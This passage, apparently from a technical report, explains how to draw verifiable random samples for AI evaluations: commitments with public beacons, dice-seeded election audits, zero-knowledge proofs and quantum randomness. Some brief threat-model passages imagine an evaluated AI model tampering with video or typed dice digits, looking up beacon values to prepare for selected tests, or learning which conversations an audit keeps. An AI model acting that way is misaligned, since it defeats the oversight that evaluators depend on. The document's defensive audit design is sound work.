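In an open network, there may be no identifiable party to fail for withholding, because participants may be anonymous, one owner can run many validators, and deliberate withholding can look the same as a lost connection. Penalties must be small enough for honest participants to survive accidents, so they may not deter a developer for whom a single draw is worth millions. Threshold methods suit such a network if an honest majority is plausible. A VDF requires no honest majority, but its security depends on hardware limits that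 cryptographers have found hard to establish.

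## Committing to a dataset, then sampling it with a public beacon

An evaluator and a developer who distrust each other can avoid the problem of withheld shares by contributing no randomness. Whoever holds the data publishes a commitment to it, and a later value from a public randomness beacon selects the sample. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol for this, called NoCherry, mainly for private AI benchmarks. Owners of these benchmarks keep the test items secret so that developers can't train on them, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. Releasing a random sample provides evidence of quality only if outsiders can be sure that the owner didn't pick the best items.

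The basic method predates NoCherry. In 2004 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, described how to select committee members at random from a list published before the random numbers existed. Election auditors sample ballots in a similar way. NoCherry adds evidence of when the owner fixed the data, without relying on a single witness.

### How NoCherry draws a sample

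Suppose a benchmark owner holds 1,000 test items and has agreed to reveal 10% of them. The draw then has six steps:

1. The owner hashes each item's own hash together with a secret random value, called a salt, which stops outsiders from confirming a guess at a question.
2. The owner lists the 1,000 hashes in a file, adds the share to reveal, a name for the audit and the number of the beacon's current round, and signs the file. This is the commitment. Karamuk and colleagues call the current round the anchor and write it as a.
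3. The owner sends the commitment to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server records the time of arrival and accepts the commitment only if round a+2 is still more than a second away.
4. When the beacon publishes its value for round a+2, each server computes which items this value selects. It then signs a receipt containing the commitment, the arrival time, the beacon value and the selection.
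5. The owner reveals the 100 selected items and their salts.
6. Anyone with the receipts can check the signatures and the beacon value, repeat the selection and compare the revealed items with their hashes. If a selected item is missing, the audit fails.

The last step needs no connection to the servers, so the evidence remains valid even if they shut down.

The beacon emits a value every three seconds, and a commitment may reach the servers at slightly different times. If each server used the next round after the commitment arrived, two servers could select different samples. The signed anchor prevents this without communication between the servers. A server that receives the commitment too late must reject it, because if it switched to a later round, it could select a different sample from the others. The owner has between two and five seconds to reach every server, depending on when in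 the current round it signs.

Anyone can recompute the selection. In *batch mode*, the beacon value and the hash of the commitment form a seed for shuffling the items and selecting exactly 100. In *per-item mode*, each item gets a pseudorandom number and is selected if that number falls below a threshold, so the sample size varies around 100. This mode suits an owner who registers items one at a time.

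A dishonest server could accept a commitment after the draw and issue a normal-looking receipt with an earlier time. The auditor therefore decides beforehand which servers' receipts to require. The guarantee holds if at least one of those servers records the time honestly and has a clock within a second of the beacon's schedule. An outside timestamping service could further prove that the commitment existed before the draw, but NoCherry doesn't include one yet.

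### Why no single party can steer drand

NoCherry uses quicknet, one of the networks of the public beacon drand. The League of Entropy, a group of organisations, runs it. Cloudflare lists itself, the University of Chile and Protocol Labs among those that set out to build the first such network. drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) reported 23 nodes, the servers that produce the values.

Each quicknet value is the hash of a digital signature on the round number. Each node holds only a share of the signing key, and more than half of the nodes must take part to produce a signature. drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020), for example, announced a plan for 22 nodes with a threshold of 12.

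The shares are points on a polynomial, as in Shamir's method. In the earlier example, three trustees could recover 806 from their points as 3 × 813 - 3 × 824 + 839. A drand node keeps its share secret and publishes only the product of the share and a value derived from the round number. If that value is 7, the three products are 5,691, 5,768 and 5,873. The same formula gives 5,642, which is 7 × 806. The nodes thus obtain a signature made with the secret key without any of them learning the key. With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide by 7 to find the shares, so drand uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a feasible way to undo the multiplication.

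This type of signature, called BLS after its inventors, depends only on the message and the key, so each round has exactly one valid value. Any large enough group of nodes computes the same value, and anyone can check it with the network's public key. Unlike an Ethereum proposer, a drand node can't affect the result by withholding its part, as long as enough others respond.

An attacker who controls a node can take enough other nodes offline that the beacon can't produce a value without the attacker's part. According to drand's *Security Model*, the attacker can then see the value first and decide when to release it. This doesn't help a dishonest benchmark owner, because an honest server stops accepting commitments before the round begins. Attackers could also halt the beacon by keeping enough nodes offline, which would delay an audit but not bias it. drand's status page recorded 100% uptime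 for the 90 days up to the end of February 2026.

Collusion is more dangerous because colluding nodes that reach the threshold can compute every future value, though they still can't change any. The sample also depends on the commitment, so an owner who knows the value of round a+2 in advance can try different salts until the sample contains none of its bad items. With 50 bad items among 1,000, this would take about 220 tries on average.

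For eight months, a single operator could have gained this power. McClurg's *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (2025) describes a flaw that let nodes send each other commands meant only for a node's own operator. A rogue operator could have repeatedly reissued the shares, accepted the new terms on behalf of the others and removed nodes until it controlled the whole key. McClurg is confident that nobody did this on any major network, because other members would have noticed immediately. The developers released a fix the day after they learned of the flaw. The faulty version had passed a line-by-line review, and outside experts had audited its cryptography. If the organisations all run the same software, the threshold therefore gives less protection than their number suggests. The member who found the flaw was writing an independent version of drand, which could reduce this risk if some nodes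 adopted it.

### Adding a second beacon

An auditor who worries about drand can combine it with another beacon. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, suggest this for public proofs that a company trained a model with privacy protections. They mainly use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) beacon, which releases 512 bits a minute. They note that XORing these bits with other sources means only one source has to be sound.

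Combining beacons is only safe if no operator can adjust its value after seeing the others, because the last to publish could otherwise choose the result. The auditor should therefore take the other beacon's value first and then use a later drand round, since drand nodes can't adapt their value to an earlier one even if they collude. The owner must commit to the dataset before either value is public. The draw is then sound if at least one of the two beacons is sound.

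The rules must also cover a missing value. If the auditor leaves it out, the operator of the second beacon can choose between two samples, as in a joint draw. It's better to wait for the late value and use a drand round that comes after it. NoCherry's current software accepts only quicknet, so an auditor would have to extend it to use another beacon. Any beacon that replaces or supplements quicknet must produce unpredictable values that anyone can verify and nobody can choose, which rules out Ethereum's RANDAO.

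### What a sample of 10% catches

Let n be the number of committed items, k the number of bad ones and m the number selected. In batch mode, the chance of selecting at least one bad item is:

**1 - C(n - k, m) / C(n, m)**

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only good items. In per-item mode, where each item has a probability p of selection, the chance is:

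**1 - (1 - p)^k**

With 1,000 items and a sample of 100, these are the owner's chances of escape in batch mode:

| Bad items | Escape with one draw | Escape with five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

If the sample is always 10% of the items, the total number of items hardly matters. With ten bad items in a set of 10,000, the chance of missing all ten is still 0.35. Such a sample is therefore likely to reveal widespread problems but can easily miss a few bad items. The formulas also hold only if reviewers recognise every bad item they see, which may be difficult when the errors in an answer key are subtle.

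A small sample can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough and the owner can't make hidden draws. Suppose an owner gains G if a single bad item escapes and loses R if the audit catches it. With a 10% chance of detection, an owner who cares only about the average outcome has no reason to cheat if R is at least nine times G. With a 5% chance, R must be at least 19 times G. But if the owner can secretly make five draws and choose which one to use, the audit catches the item only when all five select it. At a 10% chance per draw, R must then be at least 99,999 times G.

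### Blocking repeated and abandoned draws

The anchor doesn't prevent repeated draws, because an owner can register many versions of the same dataset with the same anchor. NoCherry addresses this with a *name rule*. The auditor fixes the audit's name in advance, using the owner's public key, a title and a sequence number. Servers must register only one commitment under each name, so an honest server signs a receipt for at most one version. The auditor requires a receipt from every server on its list, so one honest server ensures that only one version can pass, even if all the others help the owner cheat.

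The owner could still abandon a draw it dislikes. It learns which items the beacon selected as soon as the value is public, before the auditor has seen any receipt, so it could claim that a server didn't respond and ask to start again under a new name.

To prevent this, the auditor asks every required server which commitment it registered under the original name. If any server holds a commitment signed by the owner, that commitment is binding, and the audit fails unless the owner provides all the receipts and selected items for it. The audit also fails if the servers hold two different commitments under that name. The auditor allows a new name only if every server answers and none has registered anything under the old one. A malicious server can't frame the owner, because it can't forge the owner's signature.

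This penalizes honest owners for accidents, as does counting refusal as failure in a joint draw. If one server accepts the commitment but another is unreachable, an honest owner still fails the audit.

The name rule protects only auditors who accept just one particular name and key. Anyone can create as many signing keys as they like, so an owner could run several audits under different identities and show the best one to an auditor who accepts any key. The auditor needs an outside way to link each key to a real organisation. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry first in a video benchmark that admits institutions by invitation and gives each a single identity.

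### The 630-trial test

To test the anchor, Karamuk and colleagues ran three servers on a local network with the live drand beacon and delayed some submissions so they reached the servers at different times. They first tried the simpler rule, in which each server uses the next round after the commitment arrives. When the arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds, the servers used different rounds in half of the trials. Across all spreads, the servers used different rounds in 211 trials, and the samples differed in 208 of them.

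They then ran 630 trials with the anchor and made 1,890 submissions. The servers accepted 807 of these and used round a+2 for all of them, so no two servers disagreed. The low acceptance rate was partly deliberate, because in 420 of the trials the researchers waited one to six seconds after choosing the anchor.

The other 210 trials had no added wait, so they better show how often an honest owner would succeed. In 70 of them, the owner's software took the latest round from a public drand relay, which often lagged behind the schedule. All three servers accepted the commitment in only 39 of these trials (56%). In the other 140, the software also calculated the current round from its own clock and used the later of the two. This raised the success rate to 90%, and all 14 failures occurred when the arrivals were spread over 2.5 to 3 seconds. In each failure, two servers accepted the commitment,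 so the owner would have failed the audit under the strict version of the name rule.

An audit can allow a deadline longer than a few seconds. Karamuk and colleagues note that a later selection round would give submissions more time to arrive. If the rule used a round one hour after the anchor, the owner could resend the same commitment to a server that had missed it, and the value would still be unpredictable. The tests didn't measure delays on the wider internet or differences between independent clocks, and the current version has not yet been used in practice.

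### Letting the model's owner do most of the work

NoCherry can show that a benchmark's questions are sound, but someone still has to run the model on them and grade its answers. This can be expensive, especially if people do the grading. Couteau and colleagues study how the model's owner could do most of this work, even though the auditor doesn't trust the owner.

Suppose the owner claims that its model answers 80% of questions correctly. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of 80%, and reject it if the rate is more than six points away. The difference between these two limits, here five points, is the *tolerance gap*, g. In the simplest protocol, the two sides agree on a random sample of questions, and the owner sends a grade for every answer. The auditor checks that the average grade is close to 80%, then regrades a few randomly chosen answers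 and rejects the claim if any grade is wrong.

If the claim is off by more than six points, an owner with a representative sample can pass the first check only by falsifying more than a quarter of g, or 1.25%, of the grades. Random regrading soon finds one. If the auditor accepts a 1% risk that the sample is unrepresentative and a 1% risk that the regrading misses every false grade, the two sides need to grade this many answers:

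| Tolerance gap (g) | Owner | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4,239 | 182 |
| 5 points | 16,955 | 367 |
| 1 point | 423,866 | 1,840 |

Halving the gap doubles the auditor's work and quadruples the owner's. For a gap of g, the auditor grades O(1/g) answers and the owner O(1/g²), where O leaves out constant factors. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on either figure by more than a constant factor. Their more elaborate protocols require the same amount of grading but less communication.

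The reduction in work also depends on where the questions come from. If a program generates each question from a seed, either side can recreate any question, and the auditor needs to generate only the 367 it regrades. Samples of real use, such as customer conversations, can't be recreated from a seed. The auditor must collect all 16,955 itself, because an owner who supplied them could leave out the bad ones. Couteau and colleagues prove that help from the owner can't reduce this number below the order of 1/g², unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the claim is that the model never fails, a sample on the order of 1/g is enough, as with the evaluator who needs only 100 prompts to detect a failure rate above 5%.

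Generated questions are cheaper, but the auditor learns less about real use from them. If the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between generated and real questions, the overall success rate also differs by at most one point. But with the same mismatch, the success rate for a group that makes up 5% of the generated questions could differ by as much as 50 points.

With generated questions, a beacon also lets many auditors check a single run of the model. The parties first fix the model, the question generator and the grading rules. A future public value, for example from drand, then determines all the seeds. The owner runs the model on the resulting questions, and any number of auditors can check the owner's claims by regrading a few hundred answers each. The same questions can serve several grading rules, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm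 of the number of rules. With a gap of five points, 20 rules require 26,541 questions, compared with 16,955 for one rule.

The auditors can't use the same public value to choose which answers to regrade, because the owner would know the choice in advance and could falsify the other grades. Each auditor must instead use private randomness, or a beacon value published after the owner has sent its grades.

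Human graders often disagree, so a different grade doesn't always mean that the owner cheated. Couteau and colleagues give a version of the method that allows for this, but the effective gap shrinks by twice the rate of disagreement. If the owner's and the auditor's graders disagree on 2% of answers, a gap of five points shrinks to one. The auditor's work, leaving out constants, rises from 1/0.05 = 20 to 0.05/0.01² = 500. At 2.5% disagreement, there is no guarantee. This may rule out the method for judgments such as whether an answer is harmful, unless the auditor accepts a much wider gap. The framework is theoretical, and Couteau and colleagues have not built a working system.

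### Adding zero-knowledge proofs

NoCherry reveals every selected item, which owners of medical records or trade secrets may not accept. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, which avoids this with *zero-knowledge proofs*. Such a proof lets a checker verify that someone ran a calculation correctly on secret data, but reveals only the result.

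In the first part of ZKAudit, the developer publishes commitments to its training data and uses public randomness to decide the order in which the data is used in training. A dishonest developer could otherwise choose an order that makes the model behave differently on particular inputs. The developer then proves that each training step followed the rules and publishes a commitment to the finished model. In the second part, an auditor sends a program, such as one that looks for copyrighted images in the training data. The developer runs it on the committed data and model and returns the result with a proof.

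The auditor's program can also draw a random sample. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested whether a film recommendation system ranked an item lower than it should by comparing the item with a random sample of others. Estimating the item's position to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while narrowing that to one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. An audit for copyrighted images cost $108. Although the models were small, proving a single training step on one image took 47 to 328 seconds. Anyone could then check the proof in about 10 milliseconds.

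Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a version without public randomness, in which a hash of all the committed data supplies the random bits. This is weaker for sampling, because the developer can try variations of the data before committing until the hash gives a favorable sample.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit properties that a program can check, but a person has to read a benchmark question to judge whether it is fair. The proofs also can't show that the committed data is trustworthy, and ZKAudit doesn't protect against a developer or outsider who has planted harmful examples in the training data.

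### Fixing the population and freezing the model

A commitment can't show that the dataset is complete. An owner can even commit to the hash of an item that doesn't exist yet, although this becomes obvious if the beacon selects it. Election auditors separately check that no ballots are missing. An evaluator auditing a model's records could similarly compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the one on customers' bills.

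Repeated audits also gradually make a private benchmark public. If each audit reveals a random 10% of the same items, about 65% are public after ten audits. The owner then has to add new items, and each new version needs its own commitment.

The developer must also freeze the model's weights, standing instructions, tools and filters before the beacon round, because everyone sees the beacon value at the same time. If the questions come from a public generator, the developer can use the value to compute the whole test within seconds, which is as bad as a leaked list of prompts. Freezing the model matters less for a private benchmark that someone else holds, because the value reveals only which numbered items will appear. It doesn't matter for records of past behaviour, which later training can't change.

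A published hash of the frozen files isn't enough if the developer runs the test on its own computers, since it could use a different model. The evaluator should run a copy of the committed files itself. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the answers came from the committed model, but generating one may take too much computation for a large model. Couteau and colleagues assume a frozen model and consider relaxing that assumption one of the most important problems for future work.

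Even a frozen model might exploit a public beacon value. An agent with internet access could look up the value during a long test, work out which tasks were selected and prepare for the remaining ones. The evaluator can prevent this by committing to a secret random number before the beacon round, then hashing it together with the beacon value to get the seed. Only the evaluator knows the sample until it reveals the number after the test, and it couldn't have chosen the sample because it committed to the number before the beacon value was known. It must reveal the number whatever the result, or it could discard tests whose outcome it disliked.

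## Dice, lottery machines and quantum beacons

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on drand's software can take random bits from a physical process instead. US election officials roll dice, some lotteries use laboratory-certified computers, and physicists have begun to publish bits from quantum experiments. These methods differ more in how much of the draw an outsider can check than in how random their bits are.

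### Ten-sided dice and a published generator

After an election, several US states compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials keep adding ballots to the sample, up to a full hand count, until the risk of confirming a wrong outcome is below a limit they set beforehand. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) caps this limit at 5% for statewide contests in counties that compare individual ballots with their machine records. Anyone who knew in advance which ballots the officials would pull could falsify the rest without being detected by the audit.

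Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill proposed using dice to select election audit samples in 2006. Cordero (2006) complained in *Election Audits* that none of the states requiring audits specified how to make the random selection, and that counties using software left the public with nothing to watch. Some officials welcomed the dice, while others feared an association with gambling. In the basic method, each die has its own colour and supplies one digit. Rolls of 7, 3, 2 and 3 select unit 7,323, which might be a precinct, a voting machine or a ballot.

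Rolling dice separately for each item takes too long in large audits. Rivest (2008), in *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, considered a state that decides separately for each of its 5,000 precincts whether to audit it. With six dice per precinct, officials would need 30,000 rolls, which would take more than 83 hours at ten seconds a roll. If each precinct rolled its own dice, local officials might be tempted to reroll until they avoided an audit. Rivest suggested rolling 15 dice once, in public, and computing everything else from those digits with a formula that works on a $3 pocket calculator.

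Others wanted to ban computers from the selection. In 2008 Calandrino, Halderman and Felten argued in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* that this would make audits less secure, because people can watch a dice roll without being able to tell whether it is fair. Suppose four ten-sided dice pick a unit by its four-digit number, and a cheat loads one die so that it never shows a number below five. Whichever die is loaded, the dice can never pick the 625 of 10,000 units whose digits are all below five. If the dice only supply the seed of a cryptographic generator, the same loaded die reduces the seed's min-entropy by one bit, which an evaluator could make up for with 14 extra prompts.

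Colorado and several other states now roll dice to seed a pseudorandom number generator. Twenty fair rolls of a ten-sided die have 10^20 equally likely outcomes, so the seed has 20 × log2(10), or about 66.4, bits of min-entropy. OpenTally's *Deterministic random number generator specification* describes a widely used generator that starts from such a seed. The program writes the seed, a comma and a counter, hashes this text with SHA-256, and converts the result into a number in the range of the ballot list. It then raises the counter by one and repeats. The Orange County Registrar of Voters in California posts the digits 92657835917072365834 on its page *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, and anyone with the ballot list can use them to reproduce the sample.

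Nobody gains anything by searching for the 66-bit seed, because it doesn't exist before the roll and is public afterwards. Rescorla (2009) concluded in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* that cryptographic generators appear safe for audits even with modest seeds. A 66-bit seed would be a little short, though, for a test that must stay secret for years.

Rescorla found a weakness in an older shortcut, in which officials pick a random starting point in a published table of random digits. An attacker who knows the table can target the precincts that occur least often in it. In simulations with a 200,000-entry table and 1,000 precincts, 10 of them falsified, auditors had to check 540 precincts for a 99% chance of detection, compared with 368 in a truly random sample.

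### Why the dice come last

Even perfect dice don't protect an audit if someone can still change the list after the roll. In the earlier example, the audit draws 100 items from a list of 1,000, of which 50 are bad. A developer who learns the seed before the list is fixed can compute which 100 positions will be drawn and put the bad items elsewhere. The developer then escapes detection every time instead of 0.45% of the time, even though the seed has its full 66 bits of entropy.

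Colorado's rule therefore spreads the steps over several days:

1. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county sends the state its *ballot manifest*, which lists where every ballot is stored, together with a hash of the file. Counties that compare individual ballots also send the machine's record of each ballot and its hash.
2. On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting that it has announced at least a week earlier. Randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die for at least 20 digits.
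3. The state publishes the seed immediately and the selected ballots by midnight.
4. Auditors from different parties check the seals on the containers, pull the selected ballots and record the votes.

The counties commit to their lists by sending them to the Secretary of State, but the rule doesn't require the state to publish the lists or their hashes before the roll, so outsiders must trust the state's word that the lists were fixed beforehand. McBurnett (2023), in *Colorado's Risk-Limiting Tabulation Audits*, objected that the state was rolling the dice before outsiders knew which rolls would select which ballots. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the hash of the prompt list before anyone rolls the dice.

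McBurnett, who helped to write the audit software, also complained that officials had moved the rolls to Zoom, where they could have played a recording. The suggested fix was to let observers choose the colour of the next die during the call. For the 2025 audit, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) invited people to roll the dice in Denver or watch by video. People evaluating an AI model have more reason to insist on witnesses in the room. The model can't change how a die lands, but if it has access to the computers, it might alter a video stream or the digits that someone types in. Each witness should write the digits on paper and run the generator on their own computer.

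States differ in who rolls the dice for election audits. In Georgia, twenty participants each rolled one digit at an open meeting in May 2026 (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, ten Department of State employees rolled the dice on a livestream (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Texas also broadcast its rolls (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026).

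Having each person roll one digit involves more people but protects less than it seems to. A participant with a trick roll who goes last has seen the other 19 digits and can choose among ten samples. That amounts to 3.3 bits of influence, which 45 extra prompts would offset. Calandrino and colleagues' own proposal avoids this problem by having each participant roll 50 digits at home, seal them in an envelope and put it in a transparent locked box. Officials then open all the envelopes and hash the digits together. One honest sheet contains 166 bits, enough to make the seed unpredictable even if everyone else cheats. If the dice used for that sheet could show only three of their ten numbers, it would still contain 79 bits.

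Drawing the sample takes less work than examining it, whichever method evaluators use. By McBurnett's count, Colorado's auditors examined 6,454 of about 3.5 million ballot cards in 2022 and compared 233,223 votes. They found 186 discrepancies, 116 of which arose because someone pulled the wrong ballot. An evaluator's staff could similarly run the wrong prompt after a perfect draw, so the evaluator should check each prompt against the published list.

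### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton was information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the US game Hot Lotto. GGB News' *Lottery rigging case reaches Iowa Supreme Court* reports that Tipton was responsible for the software that generated the winning numbers and, according to court records, planted modified code in it. In the Hot Lotto draw of December 29, 2010, which Justice Appel of the Iowa Supreme Court recounted, a ticket Tipton had bought won a $16.5 million jackpot.

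The draw itself raised no suspicion. GGB News' *Supreme Court overturns rigging conviction* reports that lawyers for a trust in Belize presented the ticket a year later, hours before it expired, and refused to name the buyer. The lottery withheld the prize and asked for a criminal investigation. In 2014 investigators released a video of the purchase, and people recognised Tipton.

At the trial in 2015, prosecutors had only circumstantial evidence of tampering, which an appeals court later found sufficient (Courthouse News). The Iowa Supreme Court nevertheless threw out the conviction in June 2017 because the state had brought charges too late (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court’s lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). Before that ruling, Tipton had signed a plea agreement that covered jackpots in several states (Associated Press, carried by Hanson, 2017, *Court says verdict in Iowa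 lottery rigging case was flawed*). He pleaded guilty a few days after the ruling and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

The direct evidence came from a computer that Wisconsin had used for a draw in 2007. The Associated Press reported in 2016 that forensic examiners found code on it that someone had installed after a security firm audited the machine. The code replaced the random numbers with predictable ones after 8 p.m. on May 27, November 23 and December 29, if the date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday. Tipton couldn't foresee the exact result, but he could work out a short list of possible ones. In 2018, *The New York Times Magazine* put such a list at about 200 combinations. A Hot Lotto player normally faced about 10.9 million.

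These conditions held on fewer than one evening in an average year, or about 0.04% of the time. The rest of the time the machine produced ordinary random numbers, so a laboratory could have tested billions of them without finding a flaw. The real draws also revealed little, because any single result from the list looked as random as any other.

Testing the machine with its clock set to the right evening would have exposed the code quickly. If the machine chose evenly among 200 combinations, a combination would repeat after about 18 draws on average. A tester could even simulate every hour of every possible calendar, but another insider could use a trigger that isn't a date, such as a particular serial number, and testers can't try every possible trigger.

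Certification also failed, because a certificate covers the program that the laboratory examined, and the computer in Wisconsin no longer ran only that program. Comparing the installed files with the certified ones before each draw would reveal such a change, provided someone other than the insider makes the comparison. Spare machines helped little. Courthouse News reports that Tipton submitted two sets of numbers because the result could come from either of two computers.

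An evaluator who lets a model write or maintain the sampling program runs the same risk. Suppose hidden code limits the draw to 200 possible samples of 100 prompts each. Together they contain at most 20,000 prompts, or 2% of a pool of a million. A developer with a list of these samples could train its model on all the prompts, and the model would pass every time. Adding prompts to each of the 200 samples wouldn't help, because the developer could prepare for the longer samples too.

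Seeding with dice removes the need to trust the installed program. The lottery computer generated its numbers internally, so nobody could repeat the calculation. When the seed and the generator are public, anyone can detect tampered software on the official machine by running an independent version of the generator and comparing the ballots the two select.

### What a Bell test certifies

A laboratory can't tell from one box's output whether the box produces fresh random bits or reads them from a list. Using two boxes and quantum physics, it can check this with a *Bell test*, named after the physicist John Bell. One version of the test works like a game.

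Two separated stations each receive a random question, 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1 before any signal could travel between them. Their answers must match, unless both questions are 1, in which case the answers must differ. Suppose the stations fixed their answers in advance, with a0 and a1 as the first station's answers to the two questions and b0 and b1 as the second's. To win every time, they would need:

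**a0 = b0, a0 = b1, a1 = b0, a1 ≠ b1**

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. Any fixed list therefore loses on at least one of the four pairs of questions and wins at most 75% of rounds. Quantum physics links the results of measuring entangled particles, even at a distance, so stations that measure them can win up to 85.4% of rounds. Whoever built the stations, they can't be reading from a fixed list if they keep winning more than 75% of rounds.

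The winning rate also shows how unpredictable the answers are. Pironio, Acín and colleagues derived the bound in 2010, in *Random numbers certified by Bell's theorem*. If the stations win a share w of rounds, the chance of guessing one station's answer is at most:

**½ + ½ × √(2 - 4(2w - 1)²)**

At a win rate of 85.4%, the chance of guessing an answer is at most one half, so each answer has a full bit of min-entropy. At 80%, it has 0.19 bits, and at 76% only 0.03. A real experiment needs many rounds and then an extractor to turn the answers into uniform bits. The certificate assumes that the stations don't communicate and that the devices can't foresee the questions.

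### Repairing a biased source

The method seems circular because it needs random questions. Suppose an adversary can give its preferred value a 60% chance in every bit of the evaluator's source, a kind of bias that no fixed rule can remove. The adversary can prepare answers that lose on only one pair of questions and make that pair less likely. The pair's probability falls from 25% to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the prepared answers win 84% of rounds, almost as many as the best quantum devices. At a bias of 61.7%, this version of the game can't distinguish prepared answers from those devices.

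Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner showed in *Free randomness can be amplified* (2012) that a harder game can still work. Each station has N possible questions instead of two, and the answers must satisfy 2N conditions arranged in a chain. A fixed list of answers must again violate at least one condition, so its failure probabilities across the conditions add up to at least 1. For ideal quantum devices they add up to about π²/(8N), or 0.012 with 100 questions per station. If devices fail this rarely, even an adversary who biased the questions can predict each answer barely better than by guessing.

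But choosing among more questions takes more bits from the flawed source, and their biases multiply, so Colbeck and Renner's protocol works only if the adversary can make either value of a bit no more than about 56% likely. In 2013 Rodrigo Gallego and colleagues showed that, in theory, a protocol can work with any bias short of full control. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof for a single flawed source, because the quantum devices supply new randomness and the biased bits only help to test it.

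Kulikov, Storz and colleagues have since demonstrated such *randomness amplification* in the laboratory. In *Device-independent randomness amplification* (2024), they used a Bell test on superconducting circuits to make bits from an imperfect physical source less predictable. An evaluator will rarely need this, because 20 dice or a second independent source solve the same problem far more cheaply.

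### Quantum bits that an evaluator can use

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) publishes random bits from a Bell test at NIST, the US standards institute. The apparatus measures entangled photons about 250,000 times a second, and a program at the University of Colorado extracts 512 bits from millions of results, using a seed from drand. *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (Kavuri et al., 2025) reports that the beacon made an attempt about every eight minutes during its first 40 days and succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 (99.7%).

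Each party enters its steps in a chain of hashes that refers to the other parties' chains, so nobody can grind the result by secretly replacing the measurements after seeing the extractor's seed. But the published data alone can't prove that a Bell test took place, because one ordinary computer given both questions could produce a perfect record for both stations. Outsiders therefore still have to trust NIST's account that the stations were separate and the questions unpredictable.

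A user can certify randomness from a remote quantum computer. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues sent random calculations over the internet to a 56-qubit machine built by Quantinuum. The machine had to return each result within seconds, too fast for a known classical method to imitate it. Supercomputers later checked some of the results at a combined speed of 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. The researchers certified 71,313 bits of entropy from 30,010 results, which took the machine about 18 hours at roughly two seconds each.

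These bits are spread through almost 1.7 million bits of raw results, which are not uniform, so the user still needs an extractor. The guarantee covers only a restricted class of attackers, and a faster way to simulate the calculations would weaken it. In a follow-up on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine, first posted in November 2025, researchers withheld part of each calculation until the last moment. This left an impostor about 30 milliseconds to simulate the result and allowed the user to start from an imperfect random source.

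For an evaluator who has to choose a source, the practical differences are large:

| Source | Output | Cost and people needed | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ten-sided dice | 66 bits in a few minutes | A few dollars, with witnesses from each side in the room | That the witnesses would notice a trick roll |
| Certified lottery computer | About 23 bits per Hot Lotto draw | Free to outsiders, with lottery staff at the draw | The installed software and everyone who can change it |
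| CURBy | 512 bits about every eight minutes | Free, with nobody present | The operators' account of the experiment |
| Trapped-ion computer | 71,313 bits of entropy in about 18 hours | A quantum computer and several supercomputers, used remotely | The person who set the calculations, and the limits of classical simulation |

Dice are the best choice for a major test before a model's release, because the parties have time to meet and can watch the whole draw. Audits that run every day need a beacon. CURBy is a sensible second source alongside drand, but it is not fully independent because it takes its extractor seed from drand. The trapped-ion method produces far more bits than any test seed needs, and the resources it requires are justified only for a user who can't trust any nearby device.

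A certificate for the randomness source does not cover the evaluator's own computer. Code like Tipton's could discard a perfect quantum value and use a prepared one instead. To catch this, someone else should recompute the sample from the published value with separate software. If the evaluator combines dice with a beacon, the dice should be rolled before the beacon publishes its value. The same applies to any other source that someone might be able to adjust.

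## Auditing a stream of traffic that the model helps to shape

When an auditor monitors a deployed model, the records are conversations that are still arriving, and the model influences them. A good answer invites a follow-up question, and a refusal may send the user elsewhere. The model can therefore shape the pool of conversations even if the auditor samples from it with fair dice or a sound randomness beacon. It can distort the sample relative to that pool only if it also finds out which conversations the auditor has kept.

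This kind of feedback can arise without a hostile model. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a network monitor that re-routes traffic when its estimates look suspicious, and so changes the traffic it measures next. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) mentions navigation apps, which estimate congestion from drivers' data and then send drivers down other roads. An audit also changes the traffic it samples later if the developer patches each failure as soon as it turns up in the sample.

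### Bernoulli and reservoir sampling

In *Bernoulli sampling*, the auditor keeps each conversation independently with a fixed probability p. If p is 1%, a million conversations yield a sample of 10,000, give or take 200.

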